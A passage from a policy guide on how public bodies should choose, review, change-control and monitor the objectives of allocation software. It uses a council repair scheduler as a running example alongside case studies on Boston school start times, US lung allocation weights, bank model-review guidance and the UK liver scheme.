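| Supplier replaces the language model | Old version withdrawn | 20 | 17 |
| New instruction: "Explain each booking in one sentence" | Lower computing costs | 20 | 16 |
| New instruction: "Avoid long drives" | Lower fuel costs | 20 | 9 |

All three break the minimum that the councillors approved, though the IT department might treat them as routine maintenance. The head of housing repairs should therefore see the last column before the change goes live.

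## Deciding the priorities openly

The auditor's comparison leaves the council with a choice of three options for a 100-hour day: 90 jobs, 80 jobs with at least 20 in District B, or 75 jobs with equal shares for both districts.

### Who should choose

One accountable official can decide fastest. The head of housing repairs knows the service, can change the settings this week and has to answer for the result. One official's decision is enough for a tool in the bottom tier of the inventory, such as the one that assigns meeting rooms. It is less suitable for the repair scheduler, because moving hours between districts is close to a budget decision, and tenants cannot vote an official out.

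A governing board already makes decisions of that kind, usually in public and with each member's vote on record. But its members have little time and see mostly what staff show them. The council's housing committee approved a minimum of 20 jobs in B without learning that a programmer had written it as a penalty too small to enforce that minimum.

A public consultation can bring in facts that neither officials nor board members have. A patient group spotted the age problem in the UK's liver score this way, years before the researchers did. But people choose whether to respond, and those with the most at stake may not. In structured elicitation, organizers ask many people to make the same set of designed choices and turn their answers into weights. A programmer can use these weights directly, although they depend on how the organizers phrase the questions.

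For a top-tier tool, it is best for the board to decide the priorities in public, using consultation and elicitation as evidence. Boston's school authorities did most of this and still had to withdraw their plan.

### School buses and start times in Boston

In 2016 Boston's public schools spent $120 million carrying nearly 30,000 students on 650 buses. The district staggered school start times so that one bus could make several trips each morning. In 2017 it held a contest for software to plan routes and start times, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won.

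*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) presents a routing algorithm that assigns students to stops, joins the stops into trips, and links trips for different schools so that a single bus can do them in turn. It prepares several sets of trips for each school, because the best set for one school may fit badly with the other schools' trips. It found a plan that needed only 530 buses. To ease the transition, the district took just 50 buses off the road in the first year. That saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

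The model also led Boston to improve its rule on how far students walk to their bus stop. The district had expected students of any age to walk up to half a mile. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, the algorithm showed that shorter walks for younger children would cost very little. Most students now walk no more than a fifth of a mile.

Start times were harder. A 1990 policy had put schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, which were supposed to swap times every five years, but nobody enforced the swaps. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, which researchers link to poor health in teenagers. Elementary schools in richer neighborhoods also tended to start later than those in poorer ones.

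The district began asking residents about their values in 2016 and drew four main goals from the answers:

- more high school students starting after 8:00;
- fewer elementary students finishing after 4:00;
- priority for schools with many special education students;
- savings on buses to spend in classrooms.

Boston's school district wanted to achieve all of its goals for school start times equitably. The optimizer minimized a weighted average of such goals, and the team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. In December 2017, the Boston School Committee voted unanimously that future start times should optimize these criteria.

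The proposed timetable did well on these priorities. It would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later account of the project, estimates that the timetable would have saved another $12 million a year. But it would have changed the start time at 85% of schools, with a median change of one hour.

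The plan would have moved the start time at some elementary schools from 9:30 to 7:15. A parent writing in the Dorchester Reporter counted 29 elementary schools that would start at 7:15, up from 6. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew it within two weeks and had left the job six months later, according to Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*.

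### What Boston did not ask

Bertsimas and colleagues consider strong disagreement about start times unavoidable. In a district survey, families disagreed even within one school, and each extra point of overall satisfaction could have required dozens more buses. They therefore recommend that a community agree on broad goals and let the algorithm find a timetable that serves them. They argue that the alternative, changing schools one at a time, favors schools with the loudest and best-connected parents. The survey had a similar bias, since schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. The researchers call the protesters' concerns legitimate and propose adding them to the model as further objectives.

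In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman puts more of the blame on the process. The consultation reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, and included 17 community meetings. But in a companion essay in the same publication, Goodman argues that officials asked people what they wanted in the abstract and gave them almost no contact with the model. Families could not try different priorities or see how each would change their own mornings. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* adds that very few parents had understood that starting high schools later would mean starting younger children earlier.

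Officials had also considered keeping overall change small, but other goals took priority. When a formula gives stability no weight, moving a hundred schools for a slight gain elsewhere counts as an improvement.

People could also support "equity" without agreeing on what it meant, so a unanimous vote for equitable start times did not settle which meaning to use. Under the old timetable, white students were the only major racial group whose most common start time was the popular slot between 8:00 and 9:00, and only 39% of them had it. The plan would have given that slot to about 54% of students in every major group, which was much fairer by this measure. But the NAACP, a civil rights organization, opposed the plan because poorer families have less flexibility to rearrange work and childcare. Goodman points out that equity could mean equal shares of the good start times, equal shares of the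 disruption, or the best times for those who need them most.

Goodman concedes that too many families might have rejected the change however well the district explained it. Nobody offered them a timetable that gave more weight to stability, so there is no way to know. K-12 Dive reports that district leaders concluded that parents needed more help to understand the trade-offs. The council should therefore consult tenants on the specific trade-offs in the repair scheduler rather than on "fast and fair repairs", which everyone will support. It should tell tenants in District A that their chance of a same-day repair would be 100%, 75% or 62.5% under the three options, and tenants in District B that theirs would be 25%, 50% or 62.5%.

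### Weights for donor lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating organs in the United States, asked people about trade-offs more directly. Its old rules offered lungs first to suitable patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital. A patient 248 miles away could therefore rank ahead of a patient 252 miles away who had a higher medical score. In 2018 OPTN began to replace such boundaries with a single weighted score for each patient, an approach it calls continuous distribution.

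To help set the weights for allocating lungs, OPTN ran a public exercise from August to October 2020. Participants compared six attributes two at a time, rating on a scale of 1 to 9 how much more one mattered than the other. The attributes were medical urgency, survival after transplant, biology that makes a patient hard to match, being under 18, having donated an organ, and placement efficiency, which mostly reflects distance.

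The technique, known as the analytic hierarchy process, calculates weights to match the ratios in the answers. Suppose a councillor says that completed jobs matter twice as much as service to District B, and that service to B matters three times as much as short drives. Completed jobs should then matter six times as much as short drives, which gives weights of 60% for completed jobs, 30% for service to B and 10% for short drives. If she says instead that completed jobs matter only twice as much as short drives, her answers conflict, and the method gives compromise weights of 48%, 35% and 17%.

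In a meeting summary, OPTN (2020) reports that nearly 200 people took part. Of these, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, relatives or donors. Many in this second group lived near Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to join. OPTN staff also inferred weights from the existing policy, much as an auditor infers them from past decisions. The last row of the table comes from the summary of the next meeting, OPTN (2020).

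| | Implied by existing policy | Lung committee's answers | Public's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Weight on being under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Distance that offsets one day less of expected survival on the waiting list | 1.2 nautical miles | 47 nautical miles | 27.2 nautical miles |

The exercise was too small and uneven to represent the public. Still, the existing policy put about eight times as much weight on efficiency as either group did, and better sampling would probably not close that gap.

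The lung committee treated the answers as a starting point. Its members debated each pair, took informal polls and planned to repeat the exercise themselves before asking for simulations. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) tested six sets of weights on patients listed in 2018 and 2019. In the simulation, 435 patients died waiting under the old rules. The table shows how many died under each new set of weights.

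| Weight on placement efficiency | Urgency and survival after transplant weighted equally | Urgency weighted twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

The score that took effect in 2023 uses the equal weights in the top left cell. The cell to its right has 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list, but with equal weights more transplants went to the patients likely to live longest afterwards. The committee had these results before the policy began.

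The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) says that early analyses since the change show more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, both aims of the new score. But surgical teams have had to travel further. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, also found that the people who place organs were increasingly skipping patients at the top of the list. HRSA's analysis linked the rise to the new score.

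### An emergency change to the weights

In 2024, about 15% of donor lungs went to patients out of sequence. The weights used to rank patients have little effect if the people placing organs don't follow the ranking, so HRSA had good reason to act. In October 2025, OPTN's board told the lung committee to propose changes.

The committee met on November 17, 2025, and twelve members voted to leave the weight on efficiency unchanged while they monitored out-of-sequence placements, which were already falling. The simulations also suggested that a change would mean slightly fewer transplants for children and for short patients, who are disproportionately women. Members then had to choose an option in case the board insisted on a change. According to the committee's summary, OPTN (2025), nine picked a 15% weight on efficiency with a revised distance scale, and three abstained. Three days later the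 board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (board summary, OPTN 2025).

The board took the five extra percentage points for efficiency proportionally from everything else. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the new weights. The weight on waiting-list survival fell only from 25% to 23.6%, but the maximum score for efficiency rose from 40% to 64% of the maximum for waiting-list survival.

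The new weights took effect in May 2026, before the public comment period closed on July 3. In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient groups, had written to OPTN and HRSA to ask why the board had overridden its experts and whether there would be a comment period.

The board can reply that it chose the option the committee thought least harmful, that the simulated rise in deaths was within the margin of error, and that the change expires after 12 months unless the board renews or replaces it. The margin-of-error argument is weak for small groups such as children, because a simulation can easily miss a real harm to them. Patients in the western United States may also have more to lose, since a study of 3,917 candidates, reported by RT Magazine, found fewer suitable donors within reach there.

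Other organs are further behind. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* announced a pause in all new policy work on continuous distribution, which HRSA's *A Year in Review* says is to last until OPTN has dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. According to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*, the kidney and pancreas committees published a concept paper in 2021 and asked for feedback in 2022. The people who responded are still waiting for a score to be put into use.

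### Letting participants shape the objective

Lee and colleagues took a different approach in 2019 with WeBuildAI, a system for matching donated food with organizations that distribute it. Each participant builds a computer model of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the recipients, and the software combines the rankings as votes. Das (2022) writes in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* that this involves stakeholders and makes them more likely to support the result than if designers wrote the objectives alone. Participants also keep a say in every later decision without attending a meeting.

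Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (2024), propose a smaller change to the usual method. Normally a planner fixes the objective, and participants report only how much they would gain from each item. Here they also report how much they dislike inequality. Each participant's value for an allocation is then:

own benefit − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind),

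where α and β are that person's answers and the averages run over all the other participants. The planner maximizes the sum of these values.

Suppose two neighborhoods share a repair crew whose time is worth 10 points to the first and 9 to the second. The usual objective gives the first neighborhood all the crew's time, for a total of 10. If α and β are both 0.1 for each neighborhood, the new objective splits the time so that each gets about 4.7 points. The total falls by 5%, to about 9.5, but by the neighborhoods' own values the result improves from 8 to 9.5. However, the first neighborhood loses more than half its benefit, going from 10 points to about 4.7.

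Shirali and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The possible loss in total benefit, relative to the original total, grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality, regardless of how many people take part. But the worst loss for a single participant depends on that number, and with 100 participants, someone's benefit could fall to about a hundredth of what it was. These are worst cases in a theoretical model that assumes the planner can learn people's true preferences. They are still a good reason for a board to ask who loses under a popular objective, even when the total loss is small.

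### Problems with asking people

Answers depend on how the organizers frame the question. When OPTN staff converted the lung committee's answers into miles, one member found the result unsettling and said they would have answered differently with numbers attached. Members had also been thinking of survival in the first year after a transplant, while many public participants wrote about longer-term survival. This may partly explain why the committee gave urgency about three times the weight of survival after transplant, while the public weighted the two about equally.

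The remedy is to show people what their answers would do and then ask again. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a tool that lets policymakers explore the trade-off frontier as they adjust their priorities. For the council, its table of three options is enough. The council can also ignore differences between framings as long as the weight of a job in B stays below 2, since those differences don't change the plan.

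Voting can also let a majority overrule the people who would be harmed. Suppose 90 tenants rank the three options, 60 from District A and 30 from District B, and everyone votes in their own district's interest. An option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. The 90-job plan wins with 120 points, against 90 for the 80-job plan and 60 for equal shares, so B's tenants lose because they are outnumbered. The council can protect them by setting a guaranteed minimum before any vote and by publishing the results for each district separately.

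Averaging the answers can also produce a plan that was not among the options. Suppose the 60 tenants in A want a job in B to have a weight of 1, while the 30 in B want a weight of 5. The mean is about 2.3, which is high enough for the scheduler to put B first and complete only 60 jobs. The median is 1, which would give the 90-job plan. Whoever chooses between the mean and the median decides the outcome, and the committee could not see from either figure that the two districts disagree. It should see the full spread of answers and vote on complete plans.

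The preferences people report can also reflect prejudice. Das describes a 1960s Seattle committee that chose which patients would receive dialysis and relied heavily on judgments of social worth, especially economic status. A council can rule out such characteristics before it asks anyone to compare tenants, and require reasons for using any others.

Finally, participation takes time. OPTN introduced the lung score about five years after starting its overhaul. The old policy, with its 81% weight on efficiency, stayed in force in the meantime, so waiting was also a decision to keep it. If people are already being harmed, a board can adopt a temporary rule while the consultation continues, provided it publishes who is expected to lose out and when the rule will be reviewed. A housing committee with three options and two districts should need only a few months.

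### The decision record

OPTN's emergency resolution is a useful model for part of the record. It states the new weight, where the points come from, when public comment must begin and when the change expires, and the minutes give the vote. The resolution does not name the patients likely to lose or explain why the board rejected its committee's first choice. The housing committee's record should do both. This example assumes that it chooses the 80-job plan in January 2027:

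| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Option chosen | At least 20 jobs a day in District B, then as many jobs as possible |
| Expected result with 100 hours | 80 jobs: 60 of 80 in A and 20 of 40 in B |
| Options refused | 90 jobs (80 in A, 10 in B); 75 jobs (50 in A, 25 in B) |
| Reasons | The 90-job plan breaks the minimum approved in May 2026. The 75-job plan would take 10 more repairs from A to give B 5. |
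| Who loses | 20 tenants a day in A who get a repair under the current schedule; 5 a day in B who would get one under equal shares |
| Evidence and dissent | Tenants' answers by district; technicians' advice; each councillor's vote, with reasons from those against |
| Software setting | Ranked goals, replacing the half-point penalty; test schedule attached |
| Left out | Seriousness of faults, which the council does not yet record |
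| Early review | If A's share of jobs done falls below B's, which would happen with fewer than 80 technician hours or more than three hours per job in B |
| Review date | June 2027 |
| Signed by | Chair of the housing committee; head of housing repairs |

A committee that cared more about equal treatment could reasonably sign a record for the 75-job plan instead. It would then have to state in the record that 30 tenants a day in A would lose a repair they now get.

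The record should keep the new rule in force until the committee votes again, and require that vote by the review date. The council should not copy OPTN's automatic expiry, because if the rule lapsed, the scheduler would go back to its old settings and B would drop to 10 jobs a day without anyone voting for that.

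## Independent review, change control and monitoring

Suppose the housing committee has signed its decision record and a programmer has replaced the half-point penalty with ranked goals. Someone other than the programmer needs to check the new settings before the scheduler uses them. The council also needs a way to notice when a software update or a smaller budget changes who gets a repair.

### What bank reviewers do

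In bank regulation, the Federal Reserve calls this kind of checking "effective challenge". It means critical analysis of a model by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get the model changed.

An operations researcher can confirm that the allocator's solver gives District B its 20 jobs first, but has no special knowledge of whether a week without hot water is worse than a leaking roof. The review team should therefore include a housing officer and tenants from both districts. To keep the review independent, the lead reviewer should not report to the head of housing repairs, whose figures look better when technicians complete more jobs.

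The standing that a bank gives its reviewers is harder to adapt to a council. A bank wants reviewers who can get a faulty model fixed, but a reviewer who could rewrite the council's priorities would be making housing policy without being elected. The council should let the reviewer stop a release and refer it to the committee, but should not let the reviewer choose the weights.

The table covers the other parts of the bank guidance, SR 26-2.

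| Part of the guidance | What a bank does | What to add for an allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Assesses the design, assumptions, choice of data and developers' tests | Compare each term in the formula with the decision record, and ask whether those who signed it knew who would lose |
| Outcomes analysis | Compares the model's output with what happened | Measure outcomes that the formula leaves out, for each group |
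| Ongoing monitoring | Checks performance as clients, data and markets change | Check that each group still gets what the committee approved |
| Vendor products | Learns how the product works and tests it, even without the code | Obtain or infer the objective, and find out who chose each default |
| Internal audit | Evaluates whether the reviews are rigorous and staff follow the policies | Confirm that someone with authority decided the priorities and saw the reviewers' objections |

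Outcomes analysis shows why the last column is necessary. Suppose the original scheduler plans 90 jobs and technicians complete 89. A reviewer who compares the plan with the result will conclude that the model works almost perfectly, even though at least 30 tenants in District B got no repair that day.

The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if people misapply it, which is close to a concern about objectives. It also values questions from business managers affected by a model's results, especially when those results are unexpected. Tenants are in a similar position with the scheduler, but the guidance does not give customers a role in questioning results.

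Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If the need is urgent, they can start earlier, provided they explain the model's limitations to the people involved and put controls on its use. The council could do the same, with a dispatcher checking every schedule for the first two weeks.

The Federal Reserve expects a bank to understand a vendor's design even when the vendor withholds its code, and to justify any changes the bank makes to suit its own business. The council can do the same more easily if its contract gives it a test copy, notice before each update and a list of changed defaults.

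SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticize a bank simply for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. No such examiner oversees the council's scheduler, so the committee should write the review into the council's own rules. One sentence may be enough: "No change to the scheduler goes live without the reviewer's signature."

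### Who does what in the AQuA Book

The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), now in its second edition, is the UK government's guidance on checking analysis. It defines a model broadly enough to include prescriptive ones, which recommend what to do, so it fits an optimizer better than SR 26-2 does. It divides the work between four roles:

| Role | Duty | Who could do it in the council |
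|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | States the requirements and accepts the finished work as fit for purpose | Head of housing repairs |
| Analyst | Designs, builds and tests the model | Programmer or supplier |
| Assurer | Reviews those tests, adds others and reports errors | Analyst from another department or a neighboring council |
| Approver | Scrutinizes the work of both and confirms that the checks were adequate | Director responsible for housing |

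One person can fill several roles on a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. Checking should increase with the risk and the complexity of the analysis, and a significant effect on the public can justify more.

None of the four is responsible for deciding whether the commissioner's aim is acceptable. The assurer verifies that the analysis meets its specification and validates that it meets the needs of its intended users. The scheduler's users are the dispatchers, not the tenants. If the only goal in the specification were to complete as many jobs as possible, a scheduler that left District B with nothing could pass both checks.

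The council therefore needs a fifth role, an authority for the objective, and the housing committee should hold it. The assurer should compare the software with the committee's decision record as well as the commissioner's specification. If the two documents disagree, the committee should resolve the difference before anyone uses the software.

The sections on "black box" models are new in this edition, according to the Government Actuary’s Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025). A black box is a model whose workings people can't see or easily understand. That includes proprietary software, so a simple linear program counts if the supplier keeps its formula secret. The advice follows the stages of a project:

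- Before the work starts, the commissioner and analyst discuss whether a black box suits the problem at all.
- During design, the analyst plans how to test the model, considers automatic checks for unexpected behavior, and decides what would call for retraining. Experts in the subject have a larger part in checking the outputs.
- During the analysis, staff check that the automatic tests work and may try the model in live conditions.
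- At sign-off, the approver confirms that someone has dealt with the risks and ethical concerns. This may include arranging regular reports to the commissioner on the model's "health".

A model is healthy if it still behaves as expected, for example after the incoming data have changed. A report on an allocator should cover the model's health and state what each group received.

The AQuA Book requires the analyst and the assurer to be separate. Most of the advice on black boxes is only recommended, so staff can depart from it if they explain why. For a top-tier tool, the council should make the automatic checks and health reports mandatory too.

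### Evidence on whether review works

JPMorgan already had a group that reviewed models when it lost about $6 billion in the "London Whale" affair in 2012. A modeler in London had developed a new model for the bank's Chief Investment Office to calculate value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a bad period. According to the bank's own report, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, the model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next.

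In January 2012, the trader who supervised the modeler told him by email to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank's report found some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result. Having a separate review team was not enough, because the people who wanted the approval could still rush the review. The Federal Reserve now advises that the quality of validation depends on its rigor, not on organizational structure. The council could set the length of the review before the programmer starts and log every request to shorten it.

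We can't tell from one famous failure how often review succeeds, because a review that prevents a loss rarely makes the news. The British evidence is a little broader. In 2012 the government cancelled its competition for the West Coast rail franchise after finding mistakes in its own modeling. Sir Nicholas Macpherson then reviewed how departments checked their models, and the first AQuA Book followed in 2015. The Government Analysis Function says the book contributed significantly to cultural change in government, but gives no error rates from before and after its publication.

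The Department for Education miscalculated the schools' national funding formula for 2024–25, and its quality assurance did not detect the mistake. This case is unusually relevant because the formula divides money between schools. The department investigated, then commissioned and published an independent review, which praised the team for taking responsibility. Good review practice had not prevented the error, but it did lead to a public explanation.

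Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias and to publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for evidence of compliance at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job seekers.

The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs was out of scope. A tool is covered if, for example, its score counts for more than any other criterion. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has complied.

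Employers also have a reason not to publish audits. The researchers calculate that fines reach at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. These ratios compare one group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, and in US employment practice a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Good results may be common, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. The council should therefore not let the owner of a tool decide whether it needs a review or whether to publish the findings.

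The New York law sets no pass mark, and a fixed one could be misleading for an allocator. Under the 80-job plan, technicians do 50% of District B's jobs and 75% of District A's, a ratio of 0.67. To reach 0.8, they would do 22 jobs in B and 55 in A, for a total of 77, three fewer than the plan. A reviewer with a 0.8 pass mark would reject a plan that the committee had chosen openly and with reasons. The reviewer would do better to report the ratio and compare it with the one the committee approved.

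Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology company's blog post, gives some of the auditors' figures. Among 32 companies, city staff had found one problem and state auditors found at least 17. The city had received two complaints in two years, and only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place.

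Even a sound review achieves little if nobody acts on it. In 2023 the Comptroller also made recommendations on how the city's own agencies manage AI. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city had only partly carried them out three years later and still relied on agencies to report which tools they used. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools.

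None of these cases tests whether independent review leads to better objectives in allocation software, which is what the council most needs to know. The London Whale model estimated losses, and New York's audits compare selection rates but don't examine what a hiring score should reward. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would randomly assign reviewers to some of a group of similar schedulers and compare how well each scheduler served its users a year later.

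The council can at least test its own reviewers. The Government Analysis Function reports that the UK's energy department trains analysts on a deliberately sabotaged model. The council could put the old half-point penalty back into a copy of the scheduler and see whether the assurer notices. If the assurer misses it, the council will know its review is too weak before a real error gets through.

### Two changes to the liver scheme

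The UK's liver allocation scheme shows why a review at launch is not enough. When NHS Blood and Transplant introduced updated kidney and pancreas schemes on September 11, 2019, an "unexpected and untested change" to the liver scheme also went live. It altered how many non-emergency patients were named on the computer-generated list for each liver. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change on September 19.

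At the scheme's average rate, about 18 livers from donors with brain injuries become available in eight days. Some go to emergency patients, whom this change may not have affected. But misallocating even one of the others could matter a great deal, because nobody can take back a liver after a transplant.

Staff would probably have caught the fault if they had run the previous week's patients and donors through the old and new versions and counted the named patients on each list. Nobody meant to change the liver scheme, but it still needed that test. When several allocators share software, the council should test all of them after an update to any one.

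The second change was deliberate. Being in the hospital was a statistically significant factor in the score's models for patients without cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant set that factor to zero on May 23, 2023, after discussion in the scheme's monitoring committee and the core group of its Liver Advisory Group. Two patients who differed only in whether they were in the hospital would then get the same score.

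This change was much better controlled than the one in 2019, because two expert groups discussed it first. But the summary in the ninety-month review doesn't include the reason for the change or who moved up or down the list. There can be good reasons to drop a factor that predicts survival. For example, hospitals might differ in how readily they admit people, and a patient's priority should not depend on that. A statistical test can't determine whether such a reason is good enough, so the log should record the reason and which patients are expected to gain or lose priority.

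Emergencies need a faster procedure. On March 27, 2020, early in the pandemic, the medical team and the advisory group's chair agreed that transplant centers should consider each liver for any suitable patient, not just the one named in the offer. Offers to named patients resumed on July 9. The record shows who agreed to the change and when it ended. Any emergency change to the council's scheduler needs a record of at least these two details.

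### Change control for the scheduler

The Government Analysis Function advises that when staff run the same analysis repeatedly, checks should concentrate on version control and on each run's data and settings. The scheduler runs every day, so this advice fits it well. The log should show what changed, when, why and who changed it. The assurer also needs a set of test days with known answers:

| Test day | Committee's rule | Old settings |
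|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 100 hours | 60 in A, 20 in B | 80 in A, 10 in B |
| 80 hours | 40 in A, 20 in B | 80 in A, 0 in B |
| 160 hours | 80 in A, 40 in B | 80 in A, 40 in B |
| Snow, four hours per job in B | 20 in A, 20 in B | 80 in A, 5 in B |
| Only 40 jobs waiting in A | 40 in A, 30 in B | 40 in A, 30 in B |
| Only 15 jobs waiting in B | 70 in A, 15 in B | 80 in A, 10 in B |

The right-hand column shows what would happen if an update restored the old half-point penalty. On two of the six days the schedules are identical, so a tester who chose only those days would approve the wrong version. The last row can also reveal whether a programmer wrote the minimum of 20 jobs as a hard constraint, because B has only 15 jobs to do and the solver would find no plan.

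The results also determine who must approve a change. If no row changes, the assurer's signature is enough. If a row changes but still follows the decision record, the head of housing repairs should also approve the change. A change that departs from the record goes to the committee. Staff should keep the previous version ready to restore, since removing the fault from the liver scheme took eight days.

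Applying these rules to every small correction would slow the work, and staff might avoid the log. Automatic tests help because the scheduler can solve all six days in seconds.

### What changes when nobody touches the code

Change control won't detect a change in conditions. If the council still used its old settings and its technician hours fell from 100 to 80, District A would keep all 80 of its repairs and District B would go from 10 to none. The code would be the same, and every software test would pass. A manager who watched only total repairs would see an 11% drop, from 90 to 80.

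The committee's new rule protects District B, but a cut in hours then falls on District A:

| Technician hours | Old settings | Committee's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 in A, 10 in B | 60 in A, 20 in B |
| 90 | 80 in A, 5 in B | 50 in A, 20 in B |
| 80 | 80 in A, 0 in B | 40 in A, 20 in B |
| 60 | 60 in A, 0 in B | 20 in A, 20 in B |
| 40 | 40 in A, 0 in B | 0 in A, 20 in B |

With 40 hours, one district gets nothing under either rule. A guarantee therefore changes which district is exposed to drift but does not prevent drift, so the council has to monitor both districts.

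### Triggers for renewed approval

The council can agree in advance on triggers that send the rule back to the committee. These would suit the repair scheduler:

| Signal | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Service shares | Either district's share of jobs done moves 10 percentage points from the approved figure, averaged over four weeks |
| Overrides | The rate doubles or halves, or overrides take B below 20 jobs on three days in a month |
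| Binding constraints | The limits that determine the plan change for five working days in a row |
| New use | Anyone proposes a new kind of job or a new use for the results |
| New data | A source or definition changes, or the council starts to record something the formula left out |

**Service shares.** The decision record already calls for an early review if A's share of jobs done falls below B's, but by then A has lost 20 of its 60 daily repairs. The 10-point trigger takes effect sooner, when A's share falls from the approved 75% to below 65%. This happens when there are fewer than 92 hours.

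Small groups need a longer period. If a group makes only 10 requests in four weeks, a single repair moves its share by 10 percentage points. A significance test is a poor substitute for a threshold, because it can miss serious harm to a small group and pick up a trivial change in a large one. NHS Blood and Transplant found that the age mix of people receiving livers from donors with brain injuries had changed over the years by more than chance would explain. That is a good reason to investigate, but does not show whether the new mix is fairer.

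A low override rate can hide a large effect. Suppose dispatchers cancel three visits a day in District B and use the time for six more in District A. They have overridden less than 4% of the 80 planned visits, but B gets 17 visits instead of its guaranteed 20. The override log should therefore record which district gained and which lost.

Repeated refusals are also informative. In the liver scheme's first 90 months, 69 patients were each offered 11 or more livers, and one was offered 34. There may be good medical reasons, such as a patient who needs an unusually suitable liver. But when people keep refusing the software's offers, someone should find out what the doctors know that the score leaves out.

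**Binding constraints.** A constraint is binding when it limits the plan, and the solver can report the binding constraints each day. Under the committee's rule, with fewer than 40 hours the scheduler can't meet the guarantee and gives every hour to District B. Between 40 and 120 hours, an extra hour goes to District A. From 120 to 160 hours, all of A's jobs are done, the guarantee no longer affects the plan, and an extra hour goes to B. When the binding constraints change, the next cut or increase in hours may affect different people, even if the districts' shares have hardly changed.

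**New uses.** The Federal Reserve advises further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose. The council needs this review before a new use begins. If managers add heating failures first and wait for the monthly figures, some tenants will spend that month without heat. New uses of the results also need review. For instance, if the council started using completed repairs to decide which district needs new kitchens, district B would look as if it had fewer problems.

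**New data.** The liver score depends on hospitals sending regular updates about their patients. NHS Blood and Transplant checks whether they do, as its *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* describes. Without those updates, the computer may rank a patient by an old test result. For the same reason, the council should check how old its travel-time data is.

The committee should also reconsider the objective when better data remove a reason for its limits, such as when inspectors start to record how serious each fault is. The liver score still used its five-year limit well after longer follow-up had become possible.

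The Government Analysis Function suggests giving a model a "sunset date", after which nobody should use it. The council can set one for its travel times, but the rule should keep its fixed review date.

### Renewing the approval

When a trigger is met, the head of housing repairs should report to the committee by a set date, say within four weeks. The reviewer should also track each recommendation until someone carries it out or the committee rejects it with reasons. Otherwise, recommendations could still be unfinished after three years, as they were in New York.

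The people who run a system should not be the only ones who monitor it. The British Liver Trust says a group of liver doctors has formally monitored the UK scheme since 2018, with feedback from patients and health professionals. The 2025 review asked whether the scheme should continue in its current form. PSC Support and other patient organizations asked for peer review of the score's calculation, clear weights for each factor, and a permanent monitoring committee that includes patients. The council could give tenants from each district a seat on its own monitoring group from the start.

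Renewed approval also requires new calculations. With 80 technician hours, the guarantee for District B reduces the total from 80 repairs a day to 60. Councillors who accepted a loss of 10 repairs a day might not vote for a loss of 20.

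## How affected people can contest an allocation

Suppose the committee's new rule is in force and a tenant on Windmill Lane, in District B, asks why nobody came to fix her tap. The council checks her record and finds no mistakes in her address, the fault or the two hours the job should take. Technicians did 20 of the 40 jobs in District B that day, but not hers.

A credit agency can correct an error in a customer's file, and a lender can then approve the customer without turning anyone else away. The tenant's record contains no error, and the two hours she needs would have to come from another tenant in B or two tenants in A. A complaints procedure designed for credit files would confirm that her record is accurate and close the case.

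### Four kinds of challenge

The tenant could be objecting to any of four things, and each calls for different evidence and a different remedy.

| Challenge | Example | Evidence she needs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
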